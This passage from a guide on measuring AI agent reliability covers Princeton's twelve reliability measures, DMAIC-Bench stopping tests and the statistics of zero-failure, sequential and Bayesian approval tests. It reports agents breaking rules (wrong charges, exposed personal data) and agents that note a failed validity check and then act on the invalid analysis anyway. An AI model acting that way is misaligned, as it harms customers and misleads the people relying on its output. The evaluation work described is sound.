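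As a compromise, EverydayBench passes a task if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. The minimum prevents a strong section from making up for a missing one, but a failed arithmetic check informs the judge's score without failing the task by itself. That may be acceptable for a travel plan, but a wrong total in an account that goes straight to payment should fail the run.

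### Princeton's twelve measures

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent behaves when conditions change, or whether anyone could have predicted that a run would fail. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divided reliability into four parts, with twelve measures across them, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

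| Part | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far repeats of a case end the same way |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each kind of action are between repeats |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequences of actions are between repeats |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between repeats |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with injected faults, divided by normal success |
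| | Environment | Success with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal success |
| | Wording | Success with reworded instructions, divided by normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
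| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity where the agent did break a rule |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline cases that had passed the earlier audit. The GAIA tasks involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model ran every task five times. The researchers also gave each model five rewordings of every task, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and changed the formats of dates, field names and tool responses. After each run, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the logs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

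The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a hard constraint, as a team does when it sets a hard gate.

### Why consistent failure scores well

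Outcome consistency averages the score introduced earlier over all *T* tasks:

C = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂* − 1)²,

where *p̂* is the share of a task's repeats that succeeded. Since a task that always fails scores 1, an agent that never succeeded at anything would have perfect outcome consistency.

The effect is visible in the results. These are four of the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
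|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The agent that is right one time in six has nearly the same outcome consistency as the most accurate agent, and far higher consistency than the agent that is right half the time. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

The study's preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency, which gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. It divided the sample variance of the repeats by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) and subtracted the result from 1. For mixed pass or fail results from *K* repeats, that ratio is always *K*/(*K* − 1), which is more than 1, so the subtraction gave a negative number, which the program replaced with 0. Four successes in five therefore scored 0, while the corrected formula gives 0.36. Outcome consistency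 figures from the preprint are not comparable with the final ones.

### What improved over 24 months

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability across 24 months of model releases. On GAIA, the more open-ended of the two benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

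The contrast between accuracy and reliability comes partly from the scales. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has little room to rise because even the weakest agent gets credit for failing consistently and for doing no worse under faults than it normally does. The evidence that particular reliability measures did not change is stronger than the comparison of the two totals.

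Calibration is one of the measures that improved, especially in Claude models. In recent models, runs with a stated confidence of 80% succeed closer to 80% of the time. Discrimination, which measures how well stated confidence separates successes from failures, is more useful for deciding which runs a person should check. It improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The most accurate agent in the table scores 0.54, so a company that sent an accountant the reconciliations the agent was least confident about would catch few more errors than if it chose them at random. The best agent on this measure scores 0.75.

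The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach. Rabanser and colleagues describe most breaches as low to moderate in severity, but their scoring formula makes breaches look milder than the judge's labels do. The judge, GPT-4o, rated severity from 0 to 10 and labelled 6 to 8 "high", a level that includes exposing personal data. The formula counts most of that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5 out of 1. Even so, ten of the 15 agents have a harm severity score of 0.50 or less, which means their average breach was medium or worse.

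The fault-injection test, which nearly all agents seemed to handle well, was milder than it appears. The testing software injected a fault into 20% of calls, most often a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit error. In the published pseudocode, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. The fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). So about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent, and in a run of ten calls the agent has less than a one-in-five chance of encountering any. A company should set the fault rate from its own system logs and count only the faults that reach the agent.

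Wording made more of a difference, and several models lost accuracy when a task was rephrased without changing its meaning, mainly on GAIA. The team could run the same supplier account with the statement's columns reordered, the dates in another format, and the clerk's instructions reworded.

The study's GAIA tasks had three levels of difficulty, ranging from one or two steps to six or more, and consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. But the study did not vary the length of a real workflow, and every GAIA run had to finish within ten minutes and every τ-bench run within five, so the results can't show how any of the twelve measures would change over a 200-step reconciliation. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark, and they note that a temperature of zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that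 give the best accuracy.

### Would a capable enough agent need separate reliability tests?

Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with if that accuracy is below 100%. People can identify and exclude the tasks an agent fails on if they are the same each time, but not if they change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they see little practical use in the argument that developers should therefore just make models more capable and expect reliability to follow, because current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

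How much this reply matters depends on the success rate. With an average of 80%, outcome consistency can range from 0.36, if every task has the same 80% chance of success, to 1, if the agent always passes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. With an average of 99%, it can't be lower than 0.96. So the objection is nearly right about outcome consistency for an agent good enough to reconcile accounts without review, but it doesn't work for the other parts. A 99% success rate on neatly worded test cases doesn't show whether the agent will succeed after a supplier changes its statement, and the 1% of runs that fail could leave accounts unfinished or send payments to the wrong company.

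### Does the agent stop when it should?

In some cases the agent should stop before finishing. If a supplier's statement is missing a page, the agent should ask for the page or hand the account to a person, and any finished reconciliation is wrong. These cases are easy to leave out of a test set because people tend to collect examples of completed work.

DMAIC-Bench measures this directly, with 97 tasks that Peng and colleagues built from 15 industrial cases. The tasks use Lean Six Sigma, a quality improvement method with explicit rules about when an analysis is valid. For example, an engineer who wants to study variation in a product must first check the measuring gauge. If the gauge itself contributes too much of the variation, the later analysis is invalid, however well the engineer carries it out. At each such check, the decision is "go" if the check passes and "no-go" if it fails, which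 means the agent should stop or change course.

They made pairs of tasks that were identical up to that point except for the data, which made "go" the right decision in one and "no-go" in the other. Without the pairs, an agent that always stopped would look careful. Thirteen models attempted the tasks, and a program scored their logs. Quality experts then read the reports for a sample of 60 decisions by 11 of the models, without knowing which model had written each report.

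| Method of scoring | No-go decisions correct | Go decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program reading logs, 13 models | 19% | 92% |
| Program reading logs, sample of 60 | 17% | 90% |
| Experts judging reports, same 60 | 50% | 75% |

The two methods differ so much because the program counts a run as wrong if the agent performs a forbidden analysis, even if the report never uses it. Of 32 no-go decisions in the sample that the program marked wrong, 17 reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended something the evidence had ruled out. The other 15 withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. The experts' standard is fairer when the extra step is only a calculation, but the program's standard is right when the step is posting an entry or sending a payment, because leaving the action out of the report doesn't undo it.

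The expert figures are rough because the sample has only 40 no-go decisions and 20 go decisions. Peng and colleagues estimate that, in their reports, agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the no-go decisions they reached, with an interval from 31% to 61%. Three language models also read the reports, but their judgments matched the experts' only moderately, and their estimates of the no-go rate differed.

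In 174 of the 548 no-go errors in the logs, the agent correctly recorded that a check had failed, then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out. In those cases, the agent would have passed a test that covered only whether it could tell if the data were valid.

Telling the agents that stopping was acceptable helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra rose from 23% to 79% on no-go decisions, but fell from 82% to 67% on go decisions because it stopped too often. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% on no-go decisions with no loss on go decisions. The other 11 models also stayed below 50% on no-go decisions. In a smaller follow-up with two models, Peng and colleagues included the actual rules in the instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 25 points on no-go decisions with almost no loss elsewhere, while GPT-6 Astra lost 42 points on go decisions.

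The failure rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. On 16 genetics tasks with a detailed protocol, three OpenAI models got 62 of 72 no-go decisions right (86%). When the instructions gave the thresholds but not the consequences of crossing them, the number of correct first attempts fell from 20 out of 24 to 17. A company can't use either the 19% or the 86% as an estimate for its own workflow.

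An overall success rate can hide an agent's failure to stop when it should. If an agent should stop on 5% of accounts but stops on only half of those, and gets every other account right, its success rate is still 97.5%. The team should score these accounts separately and pair each one with a nearly identical account that the agent should finish. If the team rewrites the instructions to make the agent stop more often, it has to run both accounts in each pair again.

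## How many runs a reliability claim needs

An agent that gets exactly 90% of accounts right will often complete ten test runs without a failure, but it will complete 29 without a failure less than 5% of the time. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent's success rate is above 90%, and 29 are fairly strong evidence.

### The zero-failure rule

If an agent has success rate *R* and its runs are independent, it succeeds in all of *n* runs with probability *R*^*n*. To claim a success rate of at least *R* with confidence *C*, a team needs so many clean runs that an agent at *R* would produce them by luck with probability no more than 1 − *C*. Solving *R*^*n* ≤ 1 − *C* gives

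*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Showing 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 29 runs with no failures, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) is 28.4. Jose (2023) calls this rule the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size when each item either passes or fails.

| Success rate claimed | Clean runs, 90% confidence | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence |
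|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed, all without a failure, is about 3 divided by the failure rate the team will tolerate, so each extra nine in the success rate requires ten times as many runs. Showing the 99.74% success rate needed for forty accounts a week takes 1,151 runs without a failure, or almost 29 weeks of the agent's normal work. The section after next covers whether a workflow needs a rate this high, and the one after that covers rates too high to test.

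Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than raising the success rate being claimed. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of runs by about half, whereas going from a 95% to a 99% success rate multiplies it by five.

The same formula can be read backwards. After *n* clean runs, the lower confidence bound is (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate, 95% confidence |
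|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

So a demonstration in which an agent succeeds three times out of three is compatible with an agent that fails most of its work.

The arithmetic assumes that each trial ends in complete success or failure, that the chance of success stays the same from trial to trial, and that no trial affects another. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* sets out these conditions for equipment that either works or doesn't. Thirty repeats of one account break the last two conditions if the aim is to learn about accounts in general, a problem the next section covers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a safety test needs more than a sufficient number of trials. The test inputs must also resemble the ones that will arrive in service, and success must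 carry over to inputs the test didn't contain.

### Three repeats in development, ten for deployment

The number of repeats recommended in practice is often well below these figures. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) describe an agent for engineering analysis at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. They judge the agent by pass^k on each test case and recommend three repeats during development and at least ten for deployment, with more as the work becomes more critical or the agent more autonomous.

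Aerospace engineers use two standards for the strength of materials that can also be applied to an agent's reliability. An "A-basis" value is one that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence, and a "B-basis" value is one that 90% will exceed, with the same confidence. If each run of the agent is treated like a material sample, A-basis requires 299 runs without a failure and B-basis requires 29, the same numbers as the zero-failure rule. A claim of 50% reliability requires five.

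Ten clean repeats leave the agent well short of B-basis. They support a success rate of at least 74% on the case tested, while three clean repeats support at least 37%. An agent that is right 80% of the time would pass the ten-repeat test 11% of the time and the three-repeat test 51% of the time. Ten repeats work well as a screen for gross faults, because an agent that fails half its runs would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

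Pradas-Gómez and colleagues argue that the lower numbers are acceptable because an engineer still reviews the agent's output and remains accountable for it. That is reasonable for the system they built, in which the engineer can inspect every script and file, but it means their figure of ten doesn't apply to an agent that nobody checks. For such an agent, their own rule that *k* should rise with autonomy implies a number closer to 29 or 299.

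Pradas-Gómez and colleagues ran an agent ten times on the same task, preparing one delivery of engine loads for a structural analysis. The engine manufacturer had changed the file format, the units and the names of some points on the model, and had asked for a correction of 1.04 to certain forces. Two of these changes would have produced wrong numbers with no error message if the agent had missed them. It handled all four in every run, according to both a comparison with reference values and a language-model judge whose verdicts an expert confirmed. This is fair evidence that the agent can usually handle that delivery, but almost no evidence about how it would handle the next one, which may differ in some other way. The researchers expect a full test set to grow to hundreds of cases.

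### Allowing some failures

A test that permits no failures needs the fewest runs to support a claim, but a team can also allow up to *f* failures in *n* runs. Passing that test supports the claim at 95% confidence if an agent with exactly the claimed reliability would have *f* or fewer failures at most 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Runs to show 90% | Runs to show 95% | Runs to show 99% |
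|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), on testing software that learns to control simulated robots, gives the number of runs needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%. The number is 45 if no runs fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

These numbers come from the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which works for any result. With *f* failures in *n* runs, the lower bound *L* is the success rate that solves

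Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *L*)^*i* *L*^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *f*.

The left side is the chance that an agent with success rate *L* has *f* or fewer failures in *n* runs. If *f* is 0, the equation reduces to *L*^*n* = 0.05, which is the zero-failure rule. For an agent that succeeds in 45 runs out of 50, *L* is about 80%, ten points below the observed rate of 90%.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses almost the same example to argue that an agent test should have three possible verdicts, which are pass, fail and inconclusive. If the pass mark is 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs show neither that the agent meets it nor that it falls short, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same observed rate of 90%, the verdict is still inconclusive after 100 runs and becomes a pass at 200. An inconclusive result has to mean that the agent isn't yet approved for unreviewed work.

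The method of calculating the bound matters most when nearly every run succeeds. The usual error bar, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, has zero width when there are no failures, even after only three runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that these error bars were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

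Bowyer and colleagues also consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice, and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that does better on small samples. Their advice suits reporting benchmark scores, where an error in either direction is equally bad, but it is risky for approving an agent. With a one-sided Wilson bound, 25 clean runs would be enough to support the 90% claim, compared with 29 under Clopper–Pearson. An agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 7% chance of passing all 25. Clopper–Pearson keeps the chance of wrongly approving such an agent at or below 5%, whatever the number of runs.

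A team with a few hundred runs can tolerate an occasional failure when its target is a 99% success rate, but not when it is 99.9%. Kaur compares how well a result fits two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%. If 520 runs produce no failures, the result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. With one failure, it still favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean runs favour the lower one by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favours the higher one.

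### Approving a bad agent and refusing a good one

The 95% confidence level limits the risk of approving an agent that is not good enough, but a test can also reject an agent that is good enough. An agent with a true success rate of 95% exceeds a pass mark of 90%, yet it has a 77% chance of failing at least once in 29 runs (1 − 0.95^29). More runs, with more failures allowed, reduce the risk of wrongly rejecting an agent without increasing the risk of wrongly approving one.

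| True success rate | Approved by 29 runs, no failures | Approved by 61 runs, up to 2 failures | Approved by 179 runs, up to 11 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 23% | 41% | 81% |
| 99% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

The 29-run test can approve an excellent agent with the fewest runs, but it is a poor way to judge a good one. A team that expects a true rate of about 95% should either use something like the 179-run test or accept that it will probably refuse the agent. If the refusal is wrong, the accountant keeps reading every reconciliation and the developers look for a fault that may not exist.

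A 95% confidence level means that the test approves an agent with a success rate below 90% at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an approved agent has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested agents are good. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of its agent, of which 90 have a success rate of 89% and ten have a rate of 99%. The 29-run test approves about three of the 90 (3.4%) and seven or eight of the ten, so nearly 30% of the approved versions fall below the 90% mark.

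### Changing the rules during the test

The team has to fix the number of runs and the failures allowed before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 29 runs with no failures allowed, and one fails. In the table, 46 runs with one failure would support the same claim, so the team does 17 more. If another run fails, it extends the test to 61 runs, and after a third failure to 76. Each of these tests has an error rate just under 5% when used alone, but a team that moves from one to the next has four chances to approve the agent. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 90% passes one of them 10% of the time.

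In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own method, which uses a record with no successes to argue that an agent *can't* carry out a dangerous task. If the evaluator chooses the number of trials or the acceptance rule after seeing responses, or may also accept records that contain successes, the combined rule needs its own calculation.

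Suppose run 20 fails because the agent misread a credit note, and the developers add an instruction about credit notes. The new instruction makes it a different agent, so they have to restart the count from zero rather than strike out the failure and continue from run 21. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues likewise require a fresh evaluation after any change to the model, instructions, tools or documents.

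If a team keeps starting the test again, an unreliable agent can eventually pass by luck. An agent whose success rate stays at 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing each 29-run test, and a 21% chance of passing at least one of five. A team that expects to need up to five attempts could keep the overall risk at or below 5% by requiring 99% confidence in each, which takes 44 clean runs instead of 29. It should also draw new cases for each attempt, because the developers will have studied the old ones.

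### Stopping early

A zero-failure test can end early only when the agent fails a run, so an agent with an 80% success rate uses an average of five of its 29 runs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which can end early with either a pass or a fail. It compares two success rates, one that the team would be happy to accept and one that it must not accept, and limits the chances of failing a good agent and passing a bad one.

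Take 95% as acceptable and 85% as unacceptable, with a 5% risk of each mistake. The team keeps a running score that starts at 1 and measures how much better the results fit a 95% agent than an 85% one:

- After a success, multiply the score by 0.95/0.85, or 1.118.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.05/0.15, or one third.
- Approve the agent when the score reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. Refuse it when the score falls to 1/19. Otherwise make another run.

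The agent can reach the score of 20 needed for approval in as few as 27 runs, if all of them succeed. Each failure divides the score by three, and the agent then needs about ten more successes to make up for it.

| Failures so far | Approve when total runs reach | Refuse if this many failures occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | – |
| 1 | 38 | – |
| 2 | 49 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 6 runs |
| 4 | 70 | 17 runs |
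| 5 | 81 | 27 runs |

A fixed test with the same risks needs 93 runs and allows eight failures. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test takes about 52 runs on average if the agent's true success rate is 95%, and about 38 if it is 85%. The average is highest, at about 68 runs, when the true rate is halfway between the two.

Bhardwaj applies the method to checking whether an agent has got worse after a change. He treats a 90% success rate as acceptable and 80% as unacceptable, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. He says the fixed test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test needs 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks like a mistake, because his formulas give about 54 runs in both cases. If so, the saving is about half, not the 69% he reports for the worse agent. His experiments show a larger saving, 78%, but those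 runs cost only about three cents each.

Stopping early hardly matters when runs are this cheap and quick. At eight minutes a run, the fixed 93-run test takes about 12 hours and can finish overnight. If each run takes three hours, the same test uses 279 hours of agent time. The sequential test can end in approval after 81 hours if the agent never fails, or in refusal after 18 hours if it fails three of its first six runs. Bhardwaj estimates that complex runs on leading models cost $5 to $15 each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $52 per task on the Android benchmark. At that price, refusal after six runs would cost $312, compared with more than $4,800 for the fixed test.

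Running cases in parallel reduces this advantage somewhat, because extra runs may finish before the team can stop the test. The team can instead work in batches of ten and check the score after each. Wald's limits on the two risks still hold, and the team does at most a few unnecessary runs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies both Wald's test and such batch designs, which clinical trials use for interim checks, to evaluating AI models. The method is much older in engineering. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook* has a chapter on building a sequential plan for equipment that must work once on command, such as explosive bolts.

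The sequential test can mislead a team that uses it to approve unreviewed work, because it doesn't firmly limit the chance of approving an agent whose true success rate falls between its acceptable and unacceptable rates. In the example, an agent with a true rate of 90% would be approved about 39% of the time, so a team that can't accept 90% has to set that as the unacceptable rate. Distinguishing 95% from 90% then takes at least 55 runs, even if all of them succeed, and about 159 runs on average for an agent whose true rate is 95%.

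The order of the cases also matters. If the small accounts come first, the agent may win approval before it has handled a large one, so the team has to shuffle them. Even then, if 5% of accounts are disputed, 27 random accounts have a 25% chance of including none of them. Requiring a minimum number of runs for each important kind of case solves this but reduces the saving.

A test of this kind has no fixed end, so the team can set a maximum number of runs in advance and refuse any agent if the test hasn't reached a decision by then. This can't increase the risk of approving a bad agent, although it will turn away some good ones.

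### Using earlier evidence

A *Bayesian* estimate includes what the team knew before the test, which all these methods ignore. The team first expresses that knowledge as a *prior*, a distribution that gives more weight to the success rates the team thinks more likely. It then updates the prior with the test results to get a *posterior*, which gives the probability that the success rate exceeds 90%. People often mistake a confidence level for this probability.

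The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). After *s* successes and *f* failures, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Starting from there, each earlier success adds 1 to *a* and each earlier failure adds 1 to *b*, so earlier evidence counts like runs the team has already made.

| Evidence before the test | Prior | Further clean runs for a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 90% |
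|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 28 |
| 18 successes, at full weight | Beta(19, 1) | 10 |
| The same 18, at half weight | Beta(10, 1) | 19 |
| 7 successes and 1 failure | Beta(8, 2) | 37 |

With no earlier evidence, the Bayesian method requires 28 clean runs, almost the same number as the zero-failure rule. With 18 earlier successes, it requires only ten, the number DUCTILE recommends. But if those successes came from the previous model version, or from accounts that an accountant had tidied up first, they may deserve half weight or none. The method then requires 19 clean runs at half weight or 28 at none, and the ten new runs can't show which weight is right.

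The approach is well established where tests are expensive. *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure* applies it to components of nuclear reactor safety systems, with a prior on the failure rate that engineers fit by choosing percentiles. An agent rarely has the long service history that an established type of component may have, because its model, instructions and tools keep changing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian scoring for language models, supports reusing earlier evidence only "when justified". For unreviewed work, a sensible precaution is to write down the prior before the test and also report the result under Beta(1, 1). If the agent passes under the chosen prior but not under Beta(1, 1), the approval depends on the earlier evidence, and a reviewer should examine that evidence as closely as the new runs.

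Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, note that a Bayesian posterior remains valid when earlier results determine what to run next, whereas ordinary intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. This is true as long as the prior is right, but a team that keeps testing can still approve an agent that isn't good enough. If the team starts from Beta(1, 1) and approves as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 90% will win approval within 75 runs about 11% of the time, much as it did when the team kept extending its fixed test.

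Kher and colleagues use posteriors mainly to estimate a separate success rate for each test case. They ran a small OpenAI model with web search many times on 27 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The model answered 17 correctly in a single run, but across repeated runs, only about six questions had an estimated success rate above 90%. The model gets many of the 17 right perhaps six or seven times in ten. On the two agent benchmarks they tried, choosing the most uncertain case for each next run gave equally good estimates with 43% to 44% fewer runs. On a set of harmful requests that the model nearly always refused, this method saved almost no runs at the 95% threshold, because nearly every case needed the same large number of runs to confirm.

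## Dividing the runs between cases and repeats

With 300 runs, a team can try 300 accounts once each or 30 accounts ten times each. New cases show how the agent copes with variety in the work, and repeats show whether it is dependable on the same case. Most runs should usually go to new cases, with repeats on a small subset.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose one agent is erratic, with a 90% chance of success on every account, and another is patchy, always succeeding on 90% of accounts and always failing on the rest. Running each account once can't distinguish the two.

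| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Average pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Chance that a failed account fails again when rerun | 10% | 100% |
| Success if a check catches every failure and the agent retries once | 99% | 90% |
| Success on the rest if the always-failing accounts go to a person | 90% | 100% |

The erratic agent needs a check on each result and a second attempt when the check finds an error. If the team has no independent check, it can run every account twice and compare the ledgers. Exactly one run will be wrong for 18% of accounts, and a person can review those. Both will be wrong for 1%. Comparing runs doesn't help with the patchy agent if it makes the same mistake both times.

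The patchy agent needs a filter that sends a person the accounts the agent can't do. The filter has to use something visible before the run starts, such as the currency or the number of invoices. If the failing accounts have nothing visible in common, the team can't screen them out, and the patchy agent is no more likely than the erratic one to get every account right in a new batch.

### Intraclass correlation

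Real agents fall between these two extremes. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures where, as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between cases. Let *V*_b be the variance of the success rates of different cases, and *V*_w the average variance between repeats of the same case, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a case with success rate *p*. Then

ρ = *V*_b / (*V*_b + *V*_w).

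The erratic agent has a ρ of 0 and the patchy agent has a ρ of 1. If the average success rate is *m*, a case that has failed once will fail again with probability (1 − *m*) + ρ*m*. With a 90% success rate and a ρ of 0.5, this probability is 55%, so one retry would fix fewer than half of the failures.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ with 64 runs of each question for most models. On GAIA, the test of general assistants, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

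They treat a ρ below 0.5 as poor reliability, and trust a gain in accuracy only if ρ rises too. This is bad advice for choosing an agent. On FRAMES, GPT-5 succeeded more often than GPT-4o, both with web search (77% against 64%), but had a lower ρ (0.50 against 0.74). GPT-5 was also more likely to succeed twice in a row, since the average pass^2, which equals the success rate minus *V*_w, was 68% for GPT-5 and 57% for GPT-4o. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every account would have a ρ of 0, and adding impossible accounts to a test can raise ρ without any change in the agent. ρ is more useful for planning a test.

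### What a repeat is worth

Repeats of the same case partly duplicate one another. With *k* repeats of each case, the variance of the average success rate is larger than it would be for the same number of independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. The table shows different ways to split 500 runs between cases and repeats for an agent with a 90% success rate and a ρ of 0.5.

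| Cases × repeats | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 250 × 2 | 1.5 | 333 | 1.6 points |
| 100 × 5 | 3 | 167 | 2.3 points |
| 50 × 10 | 5.5 | 91 | 3.1 points |
| 10 × 50 | 25.5 | 20 | 6.8 points |

The team can't learn more about the average from 50 cases than it would from 100 independent runs, however many times it repeats each case. This is because the equivalent number of independent runs never exceeds the number of cases divided by ρ, the correlation between runs of the same case, which is 0.5 here.

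Mustahsan and colleagues' FRAMES results show the size of this effect. GPT-5 made 3,200 runs on only 50 questions, so the runs gave about as much information as 99 independent runs. The published 95% interval for its success rate is about ±8.5 percentage points. A simpler formula in the same study treats every run as independent and would give ±1.5 points. A team that used it would be far too confident about the success rate on new questions.

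Repeats are even more misleading in a test that allows no failures. The patchy agent has a 4% chance of completing 30 different accounts without a failure. That chance rises to 73% if the team runs three accounts ten times each, and to 90% if it runs one account thirty times. The team therefore has to count cases, not runs, when it applies the zero-failure rule. If it ran each account eight times, it can count an account as a success only if all eight runs succeeded. If 29 accounts all pass, which takes 232 runs, the team can be 95% confident that the average pass^8 is at least 90%.

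Running 232 different accounts once each would be better still. If all succeed, the single-run success rate is at least 98.7% with the same confidence. The average pass^8 can't be lower than that rate raised to the eighth power, so it is at least 90%. Repeats become useful when some runs fail and the team needs to know whether the agent fails occasionally on many accounts or consistently on a few.

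New cases can also be too alike. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which studies how reliably benchmark results rank models, proves that adding tasks from the same benchmark can't remove the uncertainty caused by a model happening to suit that benchmark or its harness. Supplier accounts have a similar problem because those from one supplier share a statement format. If the correlation within a supplier is 0.2, 250 accounts from five suppliers are worth about 23 independent accounts, while 250 from 125 suppliers are worth about 208.

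### When new cases are expensive

The case for single runs assumes that a new case costs no more than a repeat. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), on tests of code written by language models, derives the best number of repeats when preparing a case has its own cost:

*k* = √((*V*_w / *V*_b) × (cost of preparing a case / cost of a run)).

Suppose preparing an account and verifying the correct answer takes $80 of an accountant's time, a run costs $5, and ρ is 0.5, which makes the two variances equal. The best number of repeats is √16, or four. With a budget of $5,000, the options compare as follows.

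| Repeats of each account | Accounts the budget covers | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 55 | 73 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 38 | 69 |

If each run cost $52, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did on the Android tasks, the formula would give 1.2, so one run of each account would be about right. Recurring workflows have an advantage here because last year's accounts already have checked answers, though those answers need rechecking when the pass mark is high.

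### A plan for 400 runs

When old accounts are cheap to use, a team could divide 400 runs like this:

1. Run 220 different accounts once each, and use these results for the success rate and its lower confidence bound.
2. Choose 20 of the accounts at random and run each nine more times, to estimate ρ and pass^k.

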